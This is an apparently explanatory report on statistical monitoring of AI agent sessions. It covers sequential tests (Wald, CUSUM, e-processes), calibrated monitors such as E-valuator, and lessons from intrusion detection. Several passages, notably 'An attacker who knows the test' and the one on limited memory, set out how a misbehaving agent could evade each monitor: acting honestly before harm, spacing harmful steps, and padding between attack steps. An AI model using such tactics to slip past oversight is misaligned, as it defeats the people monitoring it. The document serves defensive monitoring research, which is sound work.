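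The 1% level holds only if the timing of the test doesn't depend on the data. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary significance tests lose their guarantee when someone watches the result and stops once it looks significant. A monitor that flags at the first threshold crossing is stopping in the same way.

A monitor can correct for repeated looks by dividing an error budget $\alpha$ among them, as the Bonferroni correction does. The chance of any false flag is then at most the sum of the shares, no matter how the looks depend on each other. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses the same bound for agent monitors that get several chances to raise an alarm on one task. For a 1% budget split evenly over 1,000 looks, the threshold is again 4.26 standard deviations. If the session length is unknown, the monitor can give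 look $t$ a share of $\alpha/(t(t+1))$, because these shares add up to $\alpha$ over an endless session. With the same 1% budget, the thousandth look gets a share of about 1 in 100 million, and its threshold is 5.61 standard deviations.

Dividing the false-positive budget among the looks keeps the overall rate within the limit, but it sets the threshold higher than necessary when the looks overlap, as they do with a running total. A constant threshold of about 3.4 standard deviations would be enough to hold the false-positive rate to 1% over 1,000 looks. An operator could also look once every 100 messages. The resulting ten looks need a threshold of only 3.09 standard deviations, but the monitor can then be up to 99 messages behind.

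### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published the best-known sequential test, which intrusion detectors later used to recognise network scans. It decides between two hypotheses and requires the distribution of scores under each. Let $f_0(x)$ be the probability density of a score $x$ in a harmless session and $f_1(x)$ its density in a harmful one. Each message contributes a log-likelihood ratio, and the test keeps a running total:

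$$\ell(x)=\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},\qquad S_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell(x_t)$$

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 in harmless sessions and 1 in harmful ones, and that harm affects every message from the start. The log-likelihood ratio is then $\ell(x)=x-\tfrac12$. If the first four scores are 1.2, −0.3, 2.1 and 0.9, they contribute 0.7, −0.8, 1.6 and 0.4, for a total of 1.9. The four scores together are therefore $e^{1.9}$, or about 6.7, times as likely in a harmful session as in a harmless one.

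The test flags the session when the total reaches an upper boundary $A$, clears it when the total falls to a lower boundary $B$, and otherwise waits for another message. For a false-positive rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\beta$, Wald's boundaries are

$$A=\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad B=\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Any sequence of scores that brings the total to the upper boundary $A$ or above is at least $e^A$ times as likely in a harmful session as in a harmless one. Summing the probabilities of all such sequences gives $1-\beta\ge e^A\alpha$, and setting the two sides equal gives the formula for $A$. The argument for $B$ is the same with the hypotheses swapped.

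For a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%, the boundaries are $A=\ln 900=6.80$ and $B=-2.30$. In a harmful session, the total rises by an average of 0.5 per message. It ends at 6.80 in 90% of harmful sessions and at −2.30 in the other 10%, so the average number of messages before a decision is

$$\frac{0.9\times 6.80-0.1\times 2.30}{0.5}\approx 11.8$$

A test that always reads a fixed number of messages needs 20 to achieve the same error rates. Medical statisticians use the same calculation as a benchmark for how soon a clinical trial could stop, as in *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019).

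The figure of about 12 messages leaves out overshoot, the amount by which the total passes a boundary when it crosses. According to *Wald-Kernel* (2015), the approximation assumes that each message changes the total by much less than the distance to either boundary. That assumption is poor here because one message typically moves the total by about 1 and the lower boundary is only 2.3 away. A standard correction for overshoot raises the estimated average to between 13 and 14 messages and lowers both estimated error rates by more than 40%.

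An operator who wants a strict guarantee can set $A=\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.91 in this example. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) notes that Wald's slightly lower boundary by itself guarantees only $\alpha/(1-\beta)$, or 0.11% here.

Among tests with error rates no higher than its own, the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest messages on average, in both harmful and harmless sessions, if the scores are independent and follow a single fixed distribution under each hypothesis. In *Beyond boundaries*, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) credit this result to Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz in 1948. They also describe a later proof that the test remains nearly optimal for many kinds of dependent data when both error rates are very small.

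### Harm that starts late

Wald's test is a poor fit for agent sessions because it assumes that a session is harmful from the first message or not at all. In the example, it clears a harmless session after an average of about five messages. If an agent behaves well for five messages and exports the customer records at message 500, the test will almost certainly have stopped before the export.

Removing the lower boundary keeps the monitor running, but harmless messages early in a session then delay the detection of later harm. Each harmless message lowers the total by an average of 0.5, so after 500 of them it stands at about −250. If the agent turns harmful at message 501, the total begins to rise by 0.5 per message and needs about 514 messages to reach 6.91. A session of 1,000 messages would end first. In general, a clean start of $m$ messages delays detection by about $m$ messages, so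 an agent that plans to misbehave can put off detection by working honestly first.

### Page's cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The derivation in Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, starts from the fact that nobody knows when the harm began. If it began at message $k$, only the scores from $k$ onwards are evidence of it, so the test should try every possible $k$ and keep the strongest case:

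$$W_n=\max_{1\le k\le n+1}\ \sum_{t=k}^{n}\ell(x_t)$$

The choice $k=n+1$ means that no harm has started yet and gives a sum of zero. The best starting point after a new message is either the previous best, with the new term added, or a fresh start. The monitor therefore never has to search the history:

$$W_n=\max\bigl(0,\;W_{n-1}+\ell(x_n)\bigr),\qquad W_0=0$$

The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative, so 500 harmless messages leave it close to zero instead of at −250. The monitor raises a flag when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $h$.

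Wald's test without the lower boundary has a limited chance of ever flagging a harmless session, even an endless one, but CUSUM keeps resetting and so will eventually flag any harmless session that goes on long enough. Statisticians therefore describe CUSUM's false alarms by the average run length, which is the mean number of harmless messages before a false flag. With an average run length of 1,000, about 63% of harmless 1,000-message sessions would contain a false flag.

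The table continues the example in which harm raises scores by one standard deviation. The delay is the average number of messages from the start of the harm to the flag, assuming the total is zero when the harm starts. The figures include a correction for overshoot.

| Threshold $h$ | Average run length | Harmless 1,000-message sessions flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 930 | 66% | 10 messages |
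| 7.3 | 9,500 | 10% | 15 messages |
| 9.65 | 100,000 | 1% | 20 messages |
| 12.0 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 24 messages |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds only about five messages of delay, because the run length grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows linearly. In general, the delay is roughly the logarithm of the average run length, divided by the average amount each harmful message adds to the total. Xie and colleagues describe proofs that, for independent scores with known distributions, no method with the same average run length does better in the worst case than a slight variant of CUSUM. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory within a single answer to detect where a language model starts making things up.

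Weak signals need far more data, whichever test a monitor uses. The survey by Xie and colleagues also includes a simulated example with a much weaker signal, in which the mean rises by only 0.1 standard deviations after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. That was lucky, since the average delay at that threshold would be roughly 200 observations. The average run length would be only about 900. With a threshold of 1, CUSUM raised a false alarm at observation 112.

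The Shewhart chart, another classical method, checks only the latest score, so it's equivalent to per-message monitoring. According to Xie and colleagues, it has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens, for a given rate of false alarms. It is slow to detect small, persistent changes. With the threshold of 4.26 that flags 1% of harmless 1,000-message sessions, it would take an average of about 1,800 messages to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 20 for CUSUM.

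The maximum rule catches a single message raised by six standard deviations 96% of the time, while CUSUM with $h=9.65$ catches it less than 10% of the time. When the 36 adjacent messages are each raised by one standard deviation, CUSUM catches them about 95% of the time, close to the 96% for a rolling mean of exactly the right length. CUSUM can be used without knowing the length of the harmful stretch, but its formula assumes the size of the shift.

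*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) found a similar pattern in agent runs. Its monitor predicts measurements of the agent's next step, such as features of its text and which tool it calls, and uses CUSUM to accumulate the prediction errors. On 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced faults, Dubey compared this monitor with a detector that measures how unusual each step is but keeps no memory of earlier steps. The CUSUM monitor's catch rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained after the fault began, and 40 points higher when nine or more remained.

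Many real failures don't give a monitor that much time. Dubey also tested the monitor on the trajectories from *AgentForesight*, where 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the decisive error. The AUC was 0.745, but at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

The tests so far assumed that scores are independent, which is a poor assumption for a growing-prefix monitor. E-processes can work without it. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) defines an e-value as a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. Here, the hypothesis is that the session is harmless. An e-process is a running quantity that remains an e-value whenever someone decides to stop, provided the decision uses only data seen so far.

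A bet gives the intuition. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each message that the next score will look like harm. The odds are such that the gambler can't expect to gain if the session is harmless. The gambler's wealth is an e-process, and great wealth is evidence that the session isn't harmless. Ville's inequality limits how often it misleads:

$$P\!\left(\text{the wealth } M_t \text{ ever reaches } \tfrac1\alpha\right)\le\alpha$$

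To prove this, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. The average wealth is then at least $1/\alpha$ times the chance of reaching that level. In a harmless session, the average cannot exceed 1, so the chance is at most $\alpha$. A monitor that flags at a wealth of 1,000 therefore flags at most 0.1% of harmless sessions, regardless of their length.

Wald's test without the lower boundary is a special case. The likelihood ratio $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$ averages exactly 1 over harmless scores, so the product of these ratios is an e-process. The boundary of 6.91 given above is $\ln 1000$.

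With dependent scores, the guarantee still holds if each bet is fair given everything that came before. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) states the condition as an average of at most 1 for each factor, conditional on the past. The monitor must therefore compare how likely the new score is, given the earlier scores, in harmful and harmless sessions. Multiplying ordinary ratios as though the scores were independent can cause far too many false alarms. In an extreme case, a growing-prefix monitor gives every message of a session the same score, drawn once from the harmless bell curve. The product grows without limit whenever that score is above 0.5, so the monitor flags about 31% of harmless sessions instead of 0.1%. A correct e-process would count the first score and ignore the repetitions, because they contain no new evidence.

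An e-process does not guarantee any particular catch rate. The wealth of a gambler who never bets is a valid e-process, but it never raises a flag. Harm that starts late is also as much of a problem as in Wald's test, because a gambler who bets on harm through 500 harmless messages has almost no money left when the harm begins.

One way to handle harm that starts late in a session goes back to Gary Lorden. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) describes his scheme as starting a new test with every observation and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. If a session has at most 1,000 messages, giving each test a 0.001% chance of a false alarm keeps the chance of any false alarm in the session below 1%. In the running example, the average delay is then about 23 messages, compared with 20 for the CUSUM tuned to the same rate. *Learning to Detect Shifts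 in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a related family of methods, e-detectors, which replace the likelihood ratios in CUSUM with e-processes.

### E-valuator

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to AI agents. The method starts from a verifier, a model that reads the trajectory after each step and estimates whether the agent will end with a correct answer. The verifier is a growing-prefix monitor for failure, and a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

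The method needs a set of finished runs with verifier scores and a label for each final answer, which it splits in half. On the first half, it fits a separate logistic regression for every step number. The regression at step $t$ takes all scores up to that step and estimates the probability $g_t$ of success. If $\pi$ is the overall share of successful runs, Bayes' rule turns this into an estimate of the likelihood ratio for the whole sequence of scores:

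$$M_t=\frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The regression uses the scores together, so it can account for dependence between them. If the estimate were exact, $M_t$ would be an e-process and the threshold $1/\alpha$ would suffice.

The estimate is never exact, so the method uses the second half of the data to set the threshold. It sorts the highest $M_t$ reached in each successful run and picks a threshold high enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration runs, at most a share $\alpha$ of future successful runs will exceed it. This step works for any kind of score and any dependence within a run, because it treats the whole run as one observation. The false-alarm guarantee comes from this calibration, and the likelihood ratio is used to catch more failures sooner.

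Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of mathematics problems and factual questions. On three of them, tool-using agents did the work, and Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated the probability of success. On the other three, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned in steps, and a smaller model trained to grade reasoning steps gave the scores. These verifiers were weak, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70. The main experiments used 20% of the runs for calibration and 80% for testing, over 50 random splits.

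E-valuator kept the measured false-alarm rate below the target on every dataset. Among the methods that did so, it had the highest catch rate, though it tied on some datasets. These are the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, with a target false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, fixed cut-off | 60% | 84% |
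| Estimated likelihood ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw verifier score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The second method used a variant of Ville's inequality that randomises the threshold at the last step. It missed the target slightly on HotpotQA and also missed it on three other datasets, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio. The raw score with a calibrated threshold stayed well below the target but caught few failures. One reason may be that Claude Haiku wrote its probabilities as text, probably in round numbers, so many runs would share the same lowest score and no threshold could separate them.

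The method also stopped failing runs sooner. On the mathematics dataset MATH, with a target of 30%, E-valuator stopped them after an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. By ending runs early, it kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. The other verifier-based methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

Sadhuka and colleagues also show why an accurate probability doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose a verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% a 50% chance, and both figures are exactly right. Stopping every run with a chance below 1% would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the low-probability group is 99 times as large as the other.

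The method would be hard to apply unchanged to the billing migration. Fitting a separate regression for message 900 requires many labelled sessions that reach that message, including both failures and successes. The method reuses its last regression beyond the longest length with enough data. The required calibration set also grows as the target falls. With the division between $\alpha$ and $\delta$ that Sadhuka and colleagues used, a 5% target requires at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold, a 1% target at least 765, and a 0.1% target about 10,200. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest using the method for unsafe behaviour but tested it only on wrong answers.

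### A threshold on the latest score

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, asked whether tests designed for repeated looks are necessary. Their monitor scores the output by a verifier's probability that it is safe, and raises an alarm as soon as the latest score falls below a single threshold. This is the maximum rule from the comparison of combining rules, but with the threshold set by a method called conformal risk control.

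For each candidate threshold, they count how many of $n$ safe calibration sessions would contain an alarm at any point. They then choose the strictest monitor for which

$$\frac{\text{safe sessions flagged}+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target false-positive rate per session. With 999 safe sessions and a 1% target, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. The added 1 guards against a calibration set that happens to be easy. The rate then stays below $\varepsilon$ on average over possible calibration sets. A more cautious version keeps it below $\varepsilon$ for all but a small share of those sets. In both versions each session counts once, so the dependence between its scores doesn't matter and neither does the number of checks.

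The summary *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* compares the monitor with E-valuator on mathematical reasoning and on two sets of harmful exchanges. It gives these figures for a target false-positive rate of 20%. The last two columns show how much of the output the model had produced, on average, before a correct alarm.

| Data | Caught, latest score | Caught, E-valuator | Output before alarm, latest score | Output before alarm, E-valuator |
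|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm, single exchanges | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic red-team conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The simple threshold did as well or nearly as well on three of the four. It caught far fewer cases in the red-team conversations, in which people tried over several turns to get harmful answers. These are the only multi-turn sessions in the comparison, so they most resemble an agent session. The simple threshold's earlier alarms there may be misleading, because the average covers only the cases that each monitor caught. If the simple threshold caught mainly the obvious cases, that alone would make its alarms come early.

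Schirmer and colleagues found that a calibrated threshold on raw scores was competitive, while Sadhuka and colleagues found that nearly the same method caught far less than E-valuator. The quality of the verifier may explain the difference. On FineHarm, the verifier was a model trained to judge harm token by token, and its latest score already summarised nearly all the useful information about the text so far. On the red-team conversations, the verifier was Llama Guard, a general-purpose guardrail not trained on those data. Its individual scores were less informative, so combining them helped more, as it did with the weak verifiers that Sadhuka and colleagues tested.

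In another test, changing the verifier affected the catch rate more than changing the statistical method did. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the dedicated mathematics verifier with the probabilities that Mistral-7B assigned to its own words, which required no extra computation. At a false-alarm target of 30%, the catch rate fell from over 90% to around 50% with every monitor they tried.

The same calibration can limit misses instead of false alarms, if the operator has enough sessions known to be harmful. It then no longer controls the false-alarm rate, which was high when Schirmer and colleagues set a low limit on misses. They present this option as an advantage over E-valuator, although Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping E-valuator's two hypotheses has the same effect.

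All these targets are far too loose for rare harm, which required a false-positive rate of 0.01% per session in the earlier example. Conformal risk control needs at least 9,999 sessions confirmed safe to reach that rate. Holding the rate there with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 such sessions.

### Known distributions and stable traffic

Wald's test and CUSUM both assume that the operator knows how harmless scores are distributed. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* calls this impractical for systems that take in and produce free text. Small errors in the assumed distribution matter because they accumulate. The CUSUM with a threshold of 9.65 should flag 1% of harmless 1,000-message sessions, but it flags about 5% if the average harmless score is 0.1 standard deviations higher than the operator assumed, and about 68% if it is 0.3 standard deviations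 higher. Some monitors' scores drift upward as the transcript grows, which would have the same effect late in every long session.

One response is to define harmless behaviour more broadly. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) counts a monitor as valid only if its chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below $\alpha$ under every process that fits a given model. In the example, the operator could allow for any harmless average up to 0.3. Each harmful message would then provide roughly half as much evidence, so the average delay would about double.

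Calibrating on whole sessions doesn't require assuming a particular distribution, but it does require assuming that future sessions resemble the calibration set. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists many ways this assumption can fail, including changes in users' prompts, the model, its tools and its refusal rules. A company that updates its agent every few weeks would have to collect a new calibration set each time.

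Dubey calibrated a CUSUM monitor on runs of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and then used it on another, Llama-3.1-8B, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs, and its AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUC to 0.885.

Gao found a smaller gap between intended and actual flag rates when the model did not change. The agent read tool results containing malicious instructions, and a probe predicted whether it would obey them. Gao treated ten attempts at the same task as one unit and counted the unit as flagged if any attempt triggered an alarm. On safe attempts, thresholds were meant to flag 10% of units but flagged between 18.7% and 20.0% in the test. At the threshold meant to flag 5%, a probe with an AUC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 units that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao considers 38 units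 too few for a firm conclusion about the catch rate.

In another test, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. At 95% confidence, a 10% target requires at least 29 such cases and a 5% target requires 59, so the procedure produced no threshold. Thousands of messages from the same 23 cases would not have helped, because the requirement is for independent cases.

Even a valid guarantee covers only the average over all sessions. Gao warns that the guarantee may not hold within each group, so long sessions could still have a much higher false-positive rate. An operator could set a separate threshold for long sessions, but would need a calibration set of long sessions to do so.

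### An attacker who knows the test

An attacker can't break the false-alarm guarantee by making harmful sessions look harmless, because the guarantee covers only harmless sessions. Doing so can still lower the catch rate, however, and each test has a weakness that an agent could exploit if it knew the rule.

An agent can evade Wald's test by working honestly for a long time before it does anything harmful, and it can evade CUSUM by spacing out its harmful steps. Suppose every third message is harmful and scores one standard deviation higher than usual. The average message then scores only a third of a standard deviation higher, which is less than the half that CUSUM subtracts each time, so the total keeps falling back to zero. As *Many Steps into One* (2026) points out, analyses of CUSUM with the wrong settings usually assume that the total rises after a change, so they don't cover this case.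 The plain mean over the session would catch this agent, since 333 raised messages in 1,000 lift the mean by more than ten of its own standard deviations. But the mean would be unlikely to catch an agent that did all its harm in one short burst.

A monitor can run several of these tests at once and divide the allowed false-positive rate among them. With three tests at a third of a percent each, the overall rate stays below 1%, and in the CUSUM example the stricter threshold adds only about two messages of delay. Each test can then catch attacks that the others miss, but the combination doesn't help against an agent that keeps the underlying scores low, or against a distributed attack that gets the same scores as harmless work, as in the example of the two storage folders.

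None of the experiments by Sadhuka, Schirmer, Dubey or Gao and their colleagues included an attacker who knew the monitor's rule. The people in the red-team conversations were trying to get harmful answers from a chatbot and had no monitor to evade. The catch rates therefore apply to agents that fail or misbehave without regard to the test.

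## What intrusion detection and anomaly detection found

Decades before AI agents existed, computer security researchers were searching long streams of mostly harmless events for the few that belonged to an attack. Much of their work is anomaly detection, which means learning what normal data look like and flagging whatever differs.

### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

*Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a widely used survey, distinguishes three types of anomaly. A point anomaly is a single item that is unusual compared with the rest of the data. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its context. A collective anomaly is a group of related items that are unusual together, even if each is normal alone.

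| Type | Example in the billing migration | What the monitor must read |
|---|---|---|
| Point | The agent runs a password-cracking tool | That message |
| Contextual | The agent deletes the old tables before copying them | That message and the history of the copying |
| Collective | The agent exports customer records, makes a folder public and sends the export there | All three messages together |

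A per-message monitor can recognise only point anomalies. To recognise contextual and collective anomalies, a monitor must both read more messages and know how they relate. Clifton (2022) notes in lecture slides that contextual anomalies require a notion of context, and collective anomalies require a relationship among the items, such as their order.

*Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a search for agent anomalies that went through similar stages. The researchers first turned each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged these lists over each session, and looked for unusual averages. F1 stayed below 0.70 because averaging diluted the bad steps. Comparing the trajectory with the user's task raised F1 to about 0.82 but still ignored the order of the steps, so the researchers moved to a model that reads them in sequence. The first result is weak evidence against looking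 for point anomalies, because testing each step separately would have avoided the averaging.

### Short windows of system calls

A program makes a system call whenever it asks the operating system to do something, such as open a file. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) proposed detecting attacks from the order of these calls. They ran the mail program sendmail on 112 varied test messages, which produced over 1.5 million calls, and recorded which calls followed which within a short window. They then checked new runs for patterns that were not in this record.

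Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, switched to storing every exact sequence of ten calls. Sendmail used 53 different calls, so about $10^{17}$ sequences of ten were possible, but only 1,318 occurred in normal operation. During successful attacks on sendmail and two other programs, between 1% and 38% of the ten-call sequences were absent from the database of normal sequences.

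The researchers also had to combine the results from many windows into one verdict. A count of mismatches would grow with the length of the run, so they measured how many of the ten calls in each window differed from the closest normal sequence and took the highest value in the run. They describe this measure as independent of length. But like any maximum, it can rise but not fall as a run continues.

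Mismatches during attacks came in clusters, so Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter (*Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, 1999) counted the mismatches among the latest 20 windows and raised an alarm when the count reached a threshold. With a threshold of six, the method missed only two of the attack traces, both from a tampered login program. A hidden Markov model, a more powerful statistical method, was slightly more accurate on average but took about two months to train on the largest dataset, compared with a few hours for the counting method. Results differed more between programs than between methods, and the researchers concluded that the choice of data to monitor mattered more than the model.

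False alarms were harder to assess. Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded 2,766 print jobs on 77 machines at MIT over two weeks. With 700 jobs as the normal sample, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day, and doubling the sample halved the rate. Some of these alarms pointed to real faults, such as a full disk. But the researchers had only one attack on the printing program, and they set the threshold just low enough to catch it. A threshold low enough to catch a range of attacks could produce a much higher false-alarm rate.

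Warrender and colleagues counted false positives per window and warned that a rate of 1 in 1,000 was roughly equivalent to flagging every run. The MIT print jobs averaged about 1,080 calls, so this rate means an average of about one false flag per job. If the flags clustered, they would fall in fewer jobs.

### Why a window of six calls worked

Hofmeyr and colleagues found that windows longer than six calls detected attacks no better, but that shorter ones missed an attack called decode. Six became a common choice, and Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, attributed the need for it to one trace of the decode attack. That trace contained a new sequence of six calls whose shorter parts had all occurred in normal runs, so no window of five calls would look unfamiliar.

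They tested this idea by inserting new sequences of two to nine symbols, each made entirely of familiar parts, into artificial data. The detector found a sequence only when its window was at least as long as the sequence. With a shorter window, counting mismatches over the latest 20 windows can't help, because there are no mismatches to count.

Lee and Xiang (2001) had suggested another explanation based on entropy, a measure of unpredictability. In the sendmail data, entropy fell until the next call was almost perfectly predictable, once the sequence length reached six or seven. Tan and Maxion found the same drop in completely random data. In a limited sample, most long sequences occur only once, so whatever follows them looks predictable.

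The best window length therefore depends on the attack, and an operator can't know it in advance. In the billing migration, the three steps that publish the customers' records are at messages 140, 460 and 930, so a window would have to cover 791 messages to include them all. *Modeling System Calls for IDS* proposes windows whose length varies with context, but this helps only if the longest window reaches far enough back.

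A detector can sometimes work with a shorter window if it uses weak evidence, such as rarity. Tan and Maxion also tested a detector that estimates each symbol's probability from the ones just before it. It found every inserted sequence, even with a window of two, because the familiar parts of those sequences were rare. However, harmless runs also contain rare sequences, and Warrender and colleagues found that treating rare sequences as suspicious produced consistently worse results on real programs.

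### The port-scan detector

A port scan is a search for computers on a network that run services an attacker might exploit. Scanners try many addresses without knowing which are in use, so most of their attempts fail, whereas ordinary visitors mostly connect to servers that exist. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applied Wald's test to this difference. The detector records, for each remote computer, whether its first attempt to reach each new address succeeds.

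Jung and colleagues assumed that an attempt succeeds 80% of the time for an ordinary visitor and 20% of the time for a scanner. A failure is then four times as likely to come from a scanner, so it multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4, while a success divides it by 4. They aimed to detect 99% of scanners and wrongly flag at most 1% of ordinary visitors, which sets the boundaries at

$$\frac{0.99}{0.01}=99 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.01}{0.99}=\frac{1}{99}$$

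With these settings, the detector flags a computer when its failures exceed its successes by four and clears it when its successes exceed its failures by four. Three more failures than successes give a ratio of $4^3=64$, which is too low to flag the computer, while four more give $4^4=256$, which is enough.

Under these assumptions, the test would take an average of 6.6 attempts to flag a scanner. On real traffic it took only about four, because almost all of the scanners' attempts failed. The table compares the test with two fixed-count rules on one day of traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

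| Detector | Rule for a flag | Scanners caught | Precision | Addresses tried before the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | Four more failures than successes | 96% | 96% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 20 addresses | 15% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 5 addresses within 60 seconds | 13% | 62% | 14.1 |

(For common services such as web and email, Bro counted only failed attempts.)

The difference in catch rates is less impressive than it looks, because 692 of the 813 scanners were labeled scanners for failing to connect to more than 80% of the addresses they tried, which is nearly the same property that the sequential test measures. Jung and colleagues admit that this argument is almost circular. The other 121, which Bro had already identified, provide better evidence. The sequential test caught all of them after at most six addresses, while Snort caught 63.

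The test wrongly flagged 30 (1.1%) of the 2,811 ordinary visitors that tried at least four addresses, and 29 of the 30 were web crawlers or proxies. Among all 61,456 ordinary visitors the rate was 0.05%, because most tried too few addresses for the test to reach either boundary. Similarly, when many sessions are short, an agent monitor's overall false-positive rate can understate its rate in long sessions.

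Even correct flags can be too numerous to act on. The detector identified nearly 14,000 scanners at the laboratory in one day, including computers that seemed to be infected with worms, but the site's blocking system could not handle thousands of new blocks a day.

Like Wald's test, the test is also weak against harm that starts late. The detector clears a scanner that first connects to four known servers, and in the experiment it then ignored that scanner for the rest of the day. The detector can also make errors when hosts and services come and go, as they do on many networks, because an ordinary visitor's connection attempts can then fail. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) revisited the method for this reason in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*.

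### Slow activity and limited memory

An attacker can evade a rule with a short time window by slowing down. Snort's rule never flags a scanner that tries four addresses a minute. At that speed, the scanner could try all 512 addresses of the study's smaller site in just over two hours.

The sequential test has no time limit, so an attacker who slows down still leaves evidence that the test can use. But the detector must store which addresses each remote computer has tried. If its memory has a fixed size, an attacker can fill it with a flood of connection attempts from fake addresses and then scan unnoticed. Very slow activity can also outlast the observation period. At the end of the day of traffic at the Berkeley laboratory, the test had still not classified 5 of 32 known worm-infected computers that had tried at least four addresses.

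An agent can exploit a monitor's limited memory in the same way. If the monitor reads only the latest 20 messages, the agent can put 20 harmless messages between two steps of an attack, and the two steps never appear in the same window. An exponential moving average with $\alpha=0.1$ discounts old scores more gradually, but after 44 messages a score has about 1% of its original weight.

### Credit for one hit in a long stretch

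Anomalies in sensor readings and server measurements often last for hundreds of time steps. Many engineers who look for them have scored detectors with a method called point adjustment. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) explains that this method counts every time step of an anomaly as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough to alert an operator.

Suppose a series of 10,000 time steps contains 500 consecutive anomalous steps, and a detector flags 1% of all steps at random. The detector has a 99.3% chance ($1-0.99^{500}$) of flagging at least one anomalous step. On average, it flags 5 anomalous steps and 95 normal ones.

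| Scoring of the random detector | Catch rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step by itself | 1% | 5% | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | 100% | 84% | 0.91 |
| Adjusted catch rate, original precision | 100% | 5% | 0.10 |

Point adjustment turns the 5 correct flags into 500 but leaves the 95 false ones unchanged. According to Lyu's *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026), Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores can get a nearly perfect F1 this way. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) points out that calculating precision before the adjustment avoids the problem, as the last row shows.

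The same error arises if a study credits an agent monitor for a flag anywhere in a harmful session but counts false positives per message. A monitor that flags 0.1% of messages at random will flag 63% of 1,000-message sessions, whether harmful or harmless, so its informedness is 0. The study would still report an excellent-sounding catch rate of 63% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Counting both rates per session fixes this only if the sessions are equally long. If the harmless sessions have 100 messages instead of 1,000, the random monitor flags 9.5% of them and appears to have an informedness of 0.54.

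Warrender and colleagues used mixed units of this kind. They counted false alarms per decision because some programs run for days and can raise many alarms. But they counted an attack as caught if it raised a single alarm anywhere, and their attack on the printing program consisted of 1,001 print jobs. A detector that flagged 1% of jobs at random would almost certainly have caught it, so a catch under this rule is not evidence that the detector worked. The detection was probably real, though, because Hofmeyr and colleagues had found an average of 11 mismatches per job in that attack, and comparing it with normal databases from two universities turned up nearly the same unfamiliar sequences.

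*Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) notes that point adjustment also gives a late flag the same credit as an early one. One fix is to credit only flags raised in the first $k$ steps of the stretch. With $k=10$, the random detector's chance of a hit falls from 99.3% to 9.6%. Pramod and colleagues' harm window serves a similar purpose for agent monitors.

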